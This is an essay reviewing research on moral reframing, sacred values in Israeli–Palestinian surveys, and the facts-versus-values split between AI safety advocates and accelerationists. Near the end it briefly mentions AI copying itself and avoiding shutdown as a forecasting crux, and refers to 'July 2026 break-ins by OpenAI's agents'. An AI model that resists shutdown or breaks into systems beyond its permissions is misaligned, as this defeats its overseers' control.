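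Effects were much larger when the message came from a politician. In Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer (2023), *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates*, 4,138 Americans across two experiments read about a fictional Democrat running for president in 2020 on reducing inequality. Some read that the candidate's economic plans rested on equality and social justice, and others that the same plans rested on the binding values of patriotism, family and respect for tradition. The researchers then measured support on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how much more support the candidate received with binding values than with equality.

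| Readers | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 13 points | 10 points |
| Moderates | 5 points | 4 points |
| Liberals | −4 points (could be chance) | −3 points (could be chance) |

The second experiment is stronger because the researchers registered their plan beforehand and used a nationally representative sample instead of Mechanical Turk workers. The conservatives in the table are also more conservative than those in the 2015 studies. The estimates are for people who called themselves moderately conservative, two steps to the right of the middle on a seven-point scale.

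In the first experiment, another group read about the candidate's plans with no values attached. Conservatives in that group gave the candidate the same support as those who read about equality, and 13 points less than those who read about patriotism and tradition. The appeal to patriotism and tradition therefore attracted conservatives, and the equality argument had not driven them away. How progressive the platform was mattered less. A more progressive program raised support by 4 points in the first experiment and made no clear difference in the second.

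The results were less consistent when Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer asked participants to choose between the Democratic candidate and Donald Trump. In the first experiment, conservatives were more likely to choose the Democrat after reading the binding version. In the second, the binding version helped the Democrat overall, but the researchers couldn't show that it helped more among conservatives than among others.

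One likely reason reframing does so much more for a candidate than for climate policy is that a candidate's values are part of what voters are choosing. Conservatives who read the binding version thought the candidate's values were closer to their own, and people who thought so supported the candidate more, though this link is only a correlation. A climate policy stays the same whatever reasons someone gives for it, and most Americans had formed an opinion about climate change long before they read a researcher's text.

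This explanation limits how far the result applies to the dispute over AI. The candidate was imaginary, so readers could learn his values only from the text. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Marc Andreessen have made public statements for years, and a few patriotic sentences would not change what readers already think they stand for.

Politicians seldom use moral reframing. Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer counted moral words in 46,434 segments of speech from presidential debates since 2000 and found that progressive candidates used the language of loyalty, authority and purity least. Feinberg and Willer found in 2015 that online volunteers tended to argue from their own moral values, and politicians seem to do the same.

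### Measuring a person's values instead of guessing them

Nearly all the messages described so far rest on a guess about what conservatives value. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested whether it works better to find out each person's most important value and write to that, using three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 participants. In two of the experiments, they preregistered their plans and used politically balanced samples matched to the US census.

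Care and compassion was the top value for most liberals and most conservatives. Across the political spectrum, climate messages that appealed to a person's own top value modestly increased outcomes such as concern about climate change, belief that action can help, and support for climate policies. But messages that appealed to a different value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

Together these findings count against the usual approach of aiming purity messages at conservatives in general. If most conservatives rank care as their top value, and the best message is one that fits a person's top value, then the best message for most conservatives is an argument about care, the kind environmental campaigners already use. Feinberg and Willer's 2013 experiment had suggested that purity messages work better on conservatives.

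Reinero and colleagues' finding about care depends on how researchers measure people's top values. In Graham and colleagues' 2012 scores, care came first among conservatives on questions about how relevant each value is to moral judgment, but fourth on questions about agreement with moral statements, where authority came first.

People can also respond to values other than the one they rank highest, so a purity message could still move someone who ranks care slightly higher. This may be why the purity message in Goldwert and colleagues' experiment succeeded with Republicans. The backfire among moderates and conservatives is harder to explain. Liberals may have avoided it because most already support climate action, and a badly chosen argument gives them little reason to stop.

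People in the same party differ a great deal in what they value, and an experiment on universal basic income shows that this affects how they respond. Under this policy, the government would send every adult a regular payment with no conditions. *The right message can shift support for universal basic income* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment, which was run by the political scientists Changlip Kim, Soren Jordan and colleagues. In May 2022 they asked 2,024 Americans how strongly they supported equality and traditional social norms. Each person then read either a story about baseball or one of four short articles about basic income.

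Two of the articles concerned equality. One said basic income would give everyone an "equal shot," and the other said it would divide people who work from people who don't. The other two concerned tradition. One said the payments would help families live on a single income, and the other said they would pay for drug use. Participants' own values predicted their reactions better than their party did. Republicans who valued equality became more favorable to basic income after reading the "equal shot" article, but there were only a handful of them, so that result is weak.

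Earlier attempts to win right-wing support for basic income had mixed results. Dolan describes a 2022 experiment in which arguments about shrinking bureaucracy and encouraging personal responsibility did not reduce right-wing opposition, and a 2023 study in which arguments from conservative moral principles reduced conservatives' hostility to cash assistance. The results may differ because bureaucracy is mainly an economic concern rather than a moral one, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

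A Norwegian experiment with 3,868 people shows another way a matched message can fall short. *Can moral framing reduce climate change polarization?* divides moral values into universalist ones, such as care and equality, and particularist ones, meaning loyalty, authority and purity. People with strong universalist values agreed with every framing of the appeal for climate action. People with strong particularist values tended to disagree with all but one. They liked the one about national interests and respect for local communities, and it narrowed the political gap in agreement.

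But reading a moral appeal did not change broader attitudes to climate change. People can agree with an argument because it expresses their values and still not adopt the view it supports. The researchers also found that the one appeal that worked across the divide was rare in 1,039 Norwegian opinion articles, while universalist arguments were becoming more common.

*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) finds that people in online discussions are more likely to persuade each other when they express similar values. The study covers real conversations on many topics, which few experiments do. But nobody assigned the values at random, so people who expressed similar values may have been easier to persuade for other reasons, such as already agreeing on most things.

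### The average across hundreds of experiments

*Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experimental tests of messages fitted to people's goals, needs or values. The tests had 206,482 participants. Some experiments concerned moral and political values, while others matched advertisements to personality or volunteering campaigns to people's reasons for volunteering.

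Matched messages were more persuasive on average, with a correlation of r = .20 between receiving the matched message and being persuaded. If scores follow a bell curve, a random reader of the matched message would be more persuaded than a random reader of the comparison message about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if matching made no difference. Other kinds of tailoring, such as matching a message to a person's age, usually have average correlations below r = .10, which corresponds to fewer than about 56 times in 100.

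The results varied widely, and an advocate can rarely arrange the conditions that produced the largest effects. Matching worked best when researchers created the motive themselves, for instance by putting participants in a certain frame of mind, instead of measuring motives people already had. It also worked best when the comparison message conflicted with the reader's motives, so part of the apparent benefit came from the mismatched message doing badly. The analysis covers studies published up to December 2018, so it includes none of the recent replications and megastudies.

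A broader review, O'Keefe and Hoeken's *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021), gives more reason for skepticism. It covers 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers of persuasive messages face, such as whether to tell a story or to stress gains instead of losses. The average difference in persuasiveness between the better and worse option was typically about r = .10.

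O'Keefe and Hoeken also checked how dependable the better option was. They used prediction intervals, which show where the result of the next study is likely to fall. The intervals included both positive and negative values, so even when one kind of message is better on average, choosing it can make the next message less persuasive. Specifying the conditions more closely, such as the type of audience, did not solve the problem.

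These figures compare one message with another, so they don't imply that persuasion fails. If two messages both work well, the difference between them will be small. O'Keefe and Hoeken's results do undermine confidence that a particular technique will beat the alternative on a new subject. There is little reason to expect a method that gave mixed results on climate change to give dependable ones on AI.

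A newer analysis by Herberz and colleagues, reported in Muser Press' *Emotional climate messages motivate more action* (2026), covers only climate messages. They combined 71 publications with 216,033 participants and found a small positive effect overall, and a somewhat smaller one in studies that followed open-science standards. Stories and messages that evoked awe at nature worked better than scientific facts. Messages about individual or collective responsibility had little or no effect, and may have provoked resistance.

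The finding about awe suggests another explanation for the purity results. Purity messages about the environment describe pristine landscapes and sacred monuments, which can move people whatever their moral foundations. That would explain why these messages persuaded both parties about equally in the megastudies. The technique might then not transfer to AI, because a purity argument about software has no comparable places to describe.

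### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement among the climate experiments comes from their different comparison groups. Goldwert and colleagues compared a reframed message with no message and found a clear gain. Voit and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues, compared theirs with other arguments for the same cause and found no gain. The first comparison shows whether a message persuades, but a campaigner who intends to speak anyway needs to know whether changing the moral values adds anything to the usual argument, which the second comparison tests. On climate change, the best evidence is that it adds little. The main exception is the candidate experiments, in which the binding version beat both the equality version and the version without values.

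Whether researchers measured or presumed people's values explains less of the difference in results than one might expect. Goldwert and colleagues presumed them and found an effect, while *Green and Good?* measured them and found no benefit from matching messages to them. Measurement does seem to protect against wrong guesses. In *Green and Good?*, a mismatch made messages seem weaker, and in Reinero and colleagues' experiments, messages based on a wrong guess backfired among the people climate campaigners most want to reach.

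That risk is greater in the dispute over AI, where an advocate doesn't even have a party average to guess from. A safety advocate might assume that every accelerationist values freedom most, and so appeal to freedom with someone who mainly wants faster progress in order to cure diseases. Reinero and colleagues' results suggest that this appeal could be less persuasive than a plain argument about preventing harm. Asking the person first would be easy in a conversation but impractical in an open letter or a speech.

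The results also depend on which outcome was measured. In Norway, people agreed with a well-chosen appeal, but it did not change their climate attitudes. In Voelkel and colleagues' megastudy, messages changed attitudes but not donations. The purity message in Goldwert and colleagues' experiment, however, raised real donations. Participants in that experiment wrote about the message after reading it, which may have made it more memorable. The two studies may also have asked for money in different ways.

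Few researchers have been able to show how long these changes last. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks, but only a quarter responded, too few to detect an effect. Most of the climate experiments that Herberz and colleagues analyzed measured responses after a single message. In a dispute that goes on for years, with new arguments from both camps every week, a gain of a few points right after reading could easily disappear.

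## What did symbolic concessions achieve in conflicts over sacred values?

The main evidence that symbolic concessions work still comes from the 2007 experiments by Ginges and colleagues. Unlike the readers of reframed climate messages, many of the participants had ruled out the compromise, whatever they were offered in return.

### How the researchers identified sacred values

Ginges and colleagues built their experiments into surveys of three groups in the West Bank and Gaza: 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. A peace agreement would require a lot from each group. Many settlers would have to leave their homes to make room for a Palestinian state, and the refugees' claim to a right of return is a major obstacle to a two-state solution. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

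The researchers classed people as moral absolutists if they refused any trade for peace, "no matter how great the benefit" to their people. By this measure, 46 percent of the settlers were absolutists about the Land of Israel, 54 percent of the students about both the right of return and Jerusalem, and more than 80 percent of the refugees about the right of return.

The full wording of such a question appears in a later survey of 1,200 Palestinians, which Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, published in 2013. They asked whether "in extreme circumstances it would be permissible for Palestinians to compromise" on an issue, and offered five answers:

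- compromise definitely needs to happen
- I do not object to it
- only if it brings great benefits
- only to avoid some great loss
- never, however great the benefits or losses

Only people who gave the last answer counted as holding the value sacred. The question separates people who would give up the value for a very large benefit from those who would refuse any offer, but it relies on them to report their own limits accurately.

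### One compromise in three versions

Ginges and colleagues wrote six peace deals, two for each group, with three versions of each. Each participant saw one version, chosen at random. The basic version of one of the students' deals was a compromise with nothing added. Palestinians would recognize the sacred and historic right of the Jewish people to Israel, and there would be a Palestinian state covering 99 percent of the West Bank and Gaza, alongside a Jewish state. Even this was a taboo trade-off for people who held the issues sacred.

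The second version added a material benefit, a payment from Israel to Palestine of $1 billion a year for ten years. The third version replaced the money with a symbolic concession, in which Israel would recognize the Palestinians' historic and legitimate right to their own state and apologize for all the wrongs done to them. The other five deals followed the same pattern, and all ended in two states.

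| Group | Compromise | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
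| Settlers | Israel recognizes the right of return as legitimate but takes in no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
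| Refugees | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel recognizes the right of return as historically legitimate |

In two of the deals, the material benefit was a safe and prosperous life rather than money, so the experiments tested practical gains in general.

Each participant saw only one version of the deal, so nobody could compare the apology with an earlier offer of money. *How Words Could End a War*, a popular essay by Atran and Ginges (2009), instead describes everyone responding to the same deals in order, with the symbolic one last. The original paper and a 2025 review by Atran both describe random assignment, which is probably correct.

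### How people reacted

The material benefit reduced anger, disgust and support for violent opposition to the deal among participants who opposed the compromise but did not hold the issue sacred, while it increased all three among absolutists. This contrast appeared in every experiment with settlers and students, and absolutist refugees reacted like the other absolutists.

The contrast was less clear among refugees. Sheikh and colleagues later wrote that, on the right of return, material offers had backfired even among people who did not call it sacred. Fewer than 107 of the 535 refugees were in that group, or about 35 for each version of a deal, so the evidence is thin. Still, it suggests that the question used to identify who holds a value sacred misses some people who will react badly to offers of money.

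Symbolic concessions lowered anger and disgust among absolutists in all three groups. Ginges and colleagues found that they also made extreme reactions less likely. The odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half (odds ratio 0.518). If 20 in 100 students would have reacted this way without the concession, about 11 in 100 would with it. The odds that a refugee would report joy on hearing of a suicide attack fell by almost the same proportion. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell by three quarters, which would reduce 20 in 100 to about 6.

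The results on violence are less consistent than those on anger. Average support for violence fell clearly among refugees, but the fall among settlers was only borderline (p ≈ 0.06), and Ginges and colleagues reported no such fall among students. The measure was also indirect, since settlers and refugees predicted how much their own side would support violence. A lower score therefore does not mean that they opposed violence themselves.

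The p-values for average reactions come from one-tailed tests, which test for a difference only in the direction the researchers predicted and give half the p-value of the usual two-tailed test. Doubling the settlers' p-value gives about 0.12, which is too high to rule out chance. The other results remain statistically significant after their p-values are doubled.

These results describe what people said just after hearing about an imaginary deal. They did not vote on it, and nobody checked their views a month later. The reported results also concern outrage and violence, so absolutists who became less outraged may still have rejected the compromise.

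One test of money used a real offer. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) reports that shortly before Israel removed its settlers from Gaza in 2005, the researchers showed settlers the compensation the government was then offering. The settlers fiercely rejected it, and the offers made them more willing to use violence against their own government. No one has run a comparable test of a symbolic concession.

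### Why money insults and concessions soothe

Ginges and colleagues explain the reaction to money by a moral rule against measuring sacred values on a material scale. A larger or more obvious offer makes it clearer that someone is trying to do this, so it provokes more anger. Offense at being bribed by an enemy explains less, because the United States offered the money to settlers.

The rule draws on earlier work on taboo trade-offs. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues argue that some comparisons destroy the thing compared. For example, someone who puts a price on a friendship has already failed as a friend, even if no one pays it. They therefore predicted that people would be outraged at anyone who considered such a deal, and more outraged the longer that person thought about it. In their experiments, people responded with outrage to trade-offs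 that put a price on sacred values, and tried to reaffirm their own values.

People can, however, weigh one sacred value against another. Ginges and colleagues proposed that absolutists mind a loss less if the adversary suffers a similar one, even if the adversary's loss changes nothing in practice. In support of this, the concessions seem to have calmed participants without making them more confident that a deal would be carried out peacefully or lead to peace or a state.

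In three of the six deals, the adversary renounced a sacred claim of its own, which is plainly a loss. In the other three, it recognized the participants' claim, and in one of those it also apologized. Ginges and colleagues explain the effect of both kinds of concession by equal loss, but participants may have valued the recognition itself, whatever the adversary lost by giving it. Someone planning a real gesture would need to know whether recognition is enough.

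### What leaders wanted besides a gesture

In February 2007 members of the team put similar questions to political leaders in Syria, Israel and the Palestinian territories. *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (Atran, Axelrod and Davis, 2007) reports that the leaders reacted as the public had, except that they treated a symbolic concession as necessary for opening serious talks but not sufficient for a deal.

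Musa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a peace without the right of return. When the researchers added American money for rebuilding to the proposal, he replied, "we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He was more receptive to the idea of an Israeli apology for 1948, when many Palestinians fled or were expelled. He called it important, "but only as a beginning," because Palestinians had lost houses and land and something had to be done about that.

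Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of Israel's opposition, said a Palestinian state along the 1967 borders could be acceptable if Hamas and the other main factions recognized the Jewish people's right to a state. But he also wanted proof of sincerity, such as changes to Palestinian textbooks, and a border that kept Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

These conversations are weaker evidence than the surveys. Only 14 leaders approved statements for quotation, and they heard every version of a deal one after another, so they could see what the researchers were comparing. Atran acknowledges that they may have been posturing. Some Hamas leaders also indicated that the right of return could stay non-negotiable in principle while allowing a practical settlement that included an apology, a token return of refugees and financial compensation. The leaders of Hamas's armed wing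 objected.

Offers of money had enraged absolutists in the surveys, but the leaders seem to have found compensation acceptable as part of making amends, once the other side had admitted a wrong. Atran and Axelrod describe the same order of events in 1951. Israel badly needed money, but would not discuss payment for the property of murdered Jews until Germany publicly expressed contrition. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer then acknowledged the Jews' immeasurable suffering in a speech to parliament. The concession was half-hearted, because he also claimed that most Germans had abhorred the crimes, but it was enough to start the process that led to reparations. Ginges and colleagues never tested a deal that combined a concession with money, so the evidence that the order matters comes from interviews and history.

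Atran and Axelrod also describe apologies that failed. In 2004 Donald Rumsfeld, the U.S. defense secretary, apologized to the Iraqis whom American soldiers had abused at Abu Ghraib prison, then blamed a few wayward soldiers. Many Arabs and Muslims dismissed the apology as insincere. In 2000 Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, seemed to apologize to Iran for past offenses, but added that unelected people still controlled the army and the courts. A former Iranian diplomat told the researchers that Iran's leaders took this as a call for a coup. Participants in the surveys did not have to judge the other side's sincerity or intentions, because the text told them what the other side would do.

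Sincere gestures can be hard to arrange even when they require little sacrifice. In May 2007 the team suggested that Hamas renounce the article of its covenant that cites *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, and that Israel in return renounce the old slogan that Palestine was "a land without people for a people without land." Leaders on both sides admitted that their own side's claim was false and that the other side's renunciation could be a psychological breakthrough. Fighting between Palestinian factions in Gaza ended the discussion before either side renounced anything.

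### Are sacred values only "pseudo-sacred"?

Some researchers and many policymakers doubt that sacred values are as absolute as their holders claim. They call such values "pseudo-sacred," meaning that people who say they would never trade a value will do so when the stakes rise or someone describes the choice differently. Tetlock and colleagues noted in 2000 that people may make trades they say they would refuse. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, concluded that people often accept violations of a sacred value once someone presents the trade as routine or as a tragic choice.

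*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) provides the most detailed evidence, from seven small experiments, mostly with students. In one, 50 students judged 13 actions, such as buying clothes made by young children or building a water system with lead pipes. On average, they called 57 percent of these unacceptable whatever the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to imagine a benefit that would justify each one. They could do so for about half of the actions they had ruled out, but they withdrew only about 10 percent of their refusals. In a later experiment, the share of refusals fell from 48 to 34 percent on questions that participants had reconsidered in this way, and did not change on the others.

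People were more likely to abandon an absolute refusal when the risk was small. Forty-nine people imagined themselves as officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might kill people or wipe out species. Some said they would accept no chance of a particular harm. Yet in 43 percent of those cases they approved the wheat when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. When the chance of harm was one in ten, they approved it in under 8 percent. A value with infinite weight should rule out both. Baron and Leshner concluded that such values are "strong opinions, weakly held," and suggested that negotiators could probe them in the same way.

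Ginges and colleagues replied that earlier experiments had mostly given American students unrealistic scenarios. Their own participants faced issues central to their lives, and larger benefits made the absolutists among them angrier. This is evidence against the pseudo-sacred view even if the benefits were too small, since a billion dollars a year was only about $140 for each Israeli at the time. An offer that was merely too small should have left absolutists unmoved, and the same sums softened people who did not hold the issue sacred.

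Atran and Axelrod add that a determined skeptic can explain any refusal as holding out for a better return, such as honor or eternal glory. Because this explanation fits every refusal, it can't predict when people will refuse an offer. In one of their examples, the Lakota Sioux, many of them poor, have resisted offers of hundreds of millions of dollars for the Black Hills because they see their claim to the land as part of who they are.

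The two groups tested people's refusals differently, so both could be right. Baron and Leshner made the violation smaller or less likely, or asked people to imagine exceptions. Ginges and colleagues kept the violation large and raised the payment. They did not ask settlers about giving up a single hilltop, or about a slight risk of losing the land. Even in Baron and Leshner's work, people kept about seven in ten of their refusals when asked directly to think of an exception.

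Their results also contain some support for symbolic concessions. When people with protected values thought of an exception, they more often traded like for like, such as lives for lives or species for species (20 cases), than one kind of thing for another (9 cases). Earlier questions about such trades may have prompted these answers, but the pattern fits the finding that absolutists tolerate a loss better when something of the same kind balances it.

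Real offers would give better evidence that people mean their refusals. *Religion, group threat and sacred values* (Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues, 2012) describes a study by Berns and colleagues that asked people whether any sum would make them switch positions on a list of issues. Their answers strongly predicted whether they would later sell those positions for actual money. But when Sheikh and colleagues gave 334 Americans half of this list, which ranged from belief in God to preferring Macs over PCs, the average person refused to sell 22 of 31 positions. Few people have 22 values that are sacred in the way that matters in a war, so treating every stated refusal as a sacred value probably overcounts them.

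### Later evidence from Iran and elsewhere

By 2013, according to Sheikh and colleagues, researchers had found that material incentives backfired in disputes over Iran's nuclear energy program, Islamic law in Indonesia, and Kashmir and the Babri mosque in India. According to Atran's summary of the work, sanctions meant to make Iran give up the program only increased support for it among some Iranians, mostly rural, religious supporters of the hardline government who saw nuclear development as a sacred mission tied to sovereignty and religion.

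The Iranian case shows that a policy on a modern technology can become sacred, but not whether anyone holds a position on AI in this way. It also shows that the reaction can be limited to a minority. These follow-up studies share authors with the 2007 experiments, and they replicated the backfire from money and sanctions. The finding that symbolic concessions calm people has much less support and rests mainly on the original surveys.

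The political scientist Stephen Walt, whom Atran cites, argues that moral framing makes peace harder to reach and that the two sides should bargain over things they can divide, such as territory and power. Atran replies with a January 2025 survey of 500 people in Gaza. Even after more than a year of war, most said that the realistic outcome to accept was one short of eliminating Israel. But they would need both material and symbolic concessions from Israel, including some form of the right of return.

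*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, another recent study, found more support for material terms than the 2007 experiments did. It measured how representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians valued 256 possible peace deals, and both sides preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The favorites brought practical changes to daily life, such as freedom of movement, prisoner releases and open access to holy sites. Recognition of Israel as the Jewish people's nation state, a symbolic term, was also common ground. The samples represented whole populations, so a deal that both publics favor could still enrage the absolutists among them.

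## Do the AI camps disagree about values or about facts?

Moral reframing that is well matched to listeners' values could bring safety advocates and accelerationists closer if they mainly want different things. But it gives listeners little reason to change what they expect to happen, so it would leave most of the disagreement in place if the two camps want much the same things but expect different futures.

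Disagreements about values and facts overlap, since the fairness argument for military spending worked partly by changing what liberals believed about the military's effects. A reader can accept a claim like that after a few sentences, but experts have argued for years about the probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and a short text is unlikely to settle it.

### A break-even test for delay

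A simple test shows where facts and values enter the argument. Delaying AI by a year saves more lives than it costs when:

reduction in the chance of catastrophe × lives at stake > lives lost to the delay

Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone alive, about 8.3 billion people, and a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths, around a tenth of the world's yearly total, because new treatments would arrive later. Dividing 6 million by 8.3 billion shows that the delay would break even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.07 percentage points. A reduction from 5 percent to 4.9 percent would therefore justify the delay.

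How much a year's delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe is a question of fact, although nobody can measure it directly, while whether to count future people is a question of value. The table varies these separately and shows how many lives the delay would save on average. The last column assumes that a catastrophe would also prevent 100 billion future lives, and that those lives count as much as present ones.

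| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Only people alive now count | Future people count too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 points | 83,000 | 1.1 million |
| 0.01 points | 830,000 | 10.8 million |
| 0.1 points | 8.3 million | 108 million |
| 1 point | 83 million | 1.1 billion |

Delay is worth it wherever the figure is above 6 million. Counting future people lowers the break-even point from 0.07 to about 0.006 percentage points, which changes the decision only in the second row. Speed is better in both columns of the first row, and delay is better in both columns of the last two. Whether people agree about future generations therefore doesn't determine whether they support the same policy.

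The number of lives lost to delay is also a question of fact. If AI could soon prevent nearly every death, a year's delay would lead to about 60 million more deaths, and the break-even reduction would rise to about 0.7 points. Delay might even increase the risk, for example if careful developers stopped while reckless ones continued. In that case, no way of counting lives would favor delay, and caring more about future people would strengthen the case for speed.

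Some people would reject the arithmetic altogether, either because they think nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent or because they treat the freedom to build as sacred. Disagreement with them is about values, whatever the total.

### Growth, long life and the risk of extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) weighs the economic growth AI could bring against the risk of extinction. In the simplest version of his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. A planner decides how long to use it before stopping and keeping the gains.

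Another year of AI is worth the risk if 10 percent more consumption is worth more than a 1 percent chance of losing everything, which is true as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones estimates that it is worth about six times a year's consumption today. This ratio rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

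How fast it rises depends on how much people value extra income. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the figure reaches ten when consumption is about 55 times higher. The planner then uses AI for 40 years and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), the planner follows the same rule but stops using AI after about four and a half years, at a risk of about 4 percent. The two cases assume the same facts and differ only in how much people value getting richer.

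Changing a factual assumption can matter just as much. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the limit on the value of a year of life falls from ten times a year's consumption to five. A year of life is already worth about six times a year's consumption, so the planner never uses AI.

Jones also considers AI that lengthens lives. In that case the planner accepts much more risk, because the gain and the loss are both measured in life. The accelerationist argument from economic growth depends heavily on how much people value greater wealth. Safety advocates also value curing disease, so an accelerationist argument based on it depends more on how many lives AI would save and how dangerous it is.

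The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument about long life furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only people alive now and compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal," since they will all otherwise die of something. In the simplest model, developing it raises their average life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97 percent. This assumes that people have about 40 years left now and would live another 1,400 if superintelligence goes well, so a 3 percent chance of success is worth 42 years on average.

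More complicated models allow for safety research, for discounting the future and for later years of life being worth less. Bostrom finds that accepting a high risk is often still the best choice in these models. Under many of the models' settings, the best course is to move quickly toward superintelligence and then pause before fully deploying it.

The 97 percent figure combines a bold factual assumption about longevity with a contested value judgment. It adds up years of life regardless of who receives them, and it leaves out people's wish that their children and the world should outlive them. In an online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom cautions that other factors would matter to an overall judgment. He had also planned to analyze timing from an impersonal perspective, aimed at minimizing existential risk, but left that for future work. In *Full speed ahead*,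 the mathematician Olle Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

AI researchers' public estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity cover almost the whole possible range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites estimates of 0 percent from Yann LeCun, about 50 percent from Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100 percent from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. These estimates are of the total risk and do not show how much a delay would reduce it. Still, people who differ this much about the danger probably also differ about the benefit of delay.

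The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why such estimates differ. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics in April and May 2023. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in the field.

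The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating on an online forum and making forecasts. Every two weeks, each had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

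| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

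An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The concerned group's median fell by five points, but the discussions explain little of this. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to growing government and public attention to AI risk.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap. The first was that the two groups had not engaged enough or did not understand each other. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, since participants could summarize the other side's arguments well.

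Rosenberg and colleagues also found that disagreements about the near future explained little. One of the best cruxes was whether, by 2030, independent evaluators would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They estimated that learning the answer would shrink a typical gap of 22.7 points by only about 1.2 points. Most of that reduction would come from concerned participants becoming less worried if evaluators found no such abilities.

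Disagreements about the long term mattered much more. Both groups expected very capable AI this century and considerable harm from it eventually, but disagreed about when. The concerned group put the chance of a severely bad outcome before 2100 at 35 percent, against 7.6 percent among the skeptics. For the years from 2200 to 3023, the skeptics' estimate was 20 percent and the concerned group's was 1 percent. The groups also disagreed about how likely AI systems are to develop goals that lead them to kill people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

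The last explanation was a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group reasoned from the history of less intelligent species, many of which died out after humans arrived.

The groups also trusted different people. Concerned participants would have become much less worried if leading alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had halved their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question said such a change would not affect their forecast. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, which mattered less to the concerned group.

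Rosenberg and colleagues made the most careful comparison of the two sides of the risk debate, but it is poor evidence about values. They chose participants for their forecasts and asked them mainly for more forecasts, so the study was unlikely to reveal a difference in values. The comments that touch on values suggest some common ground. Several skeptics called a 1 percent risk high, and one thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of a catastrophe killing 60 percent of humanity was 1 percent or 25 percent.

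The skeptics were not accelerationists either. The median skeptic gave a 2 percent chance that AI would push world economic growth above 15 percent in any year before 2070, compared with 43 percent for the median concerned participant. Accelerationists expect rapid progress and welcome it, so they are closer to the concerned group on the speed of change. The skeptics had more in common with Kapoor and colleagues, who think people and organizations will determine the speed of change.

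In a 2022 tournament that preceded this project, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The skeptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behavior would persuade them more than theory would. The July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents come closer to such a demonstration than anything they could have seen in 2023, so their forecasts of the risk might be higher today.

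### What AI experts believe about AI

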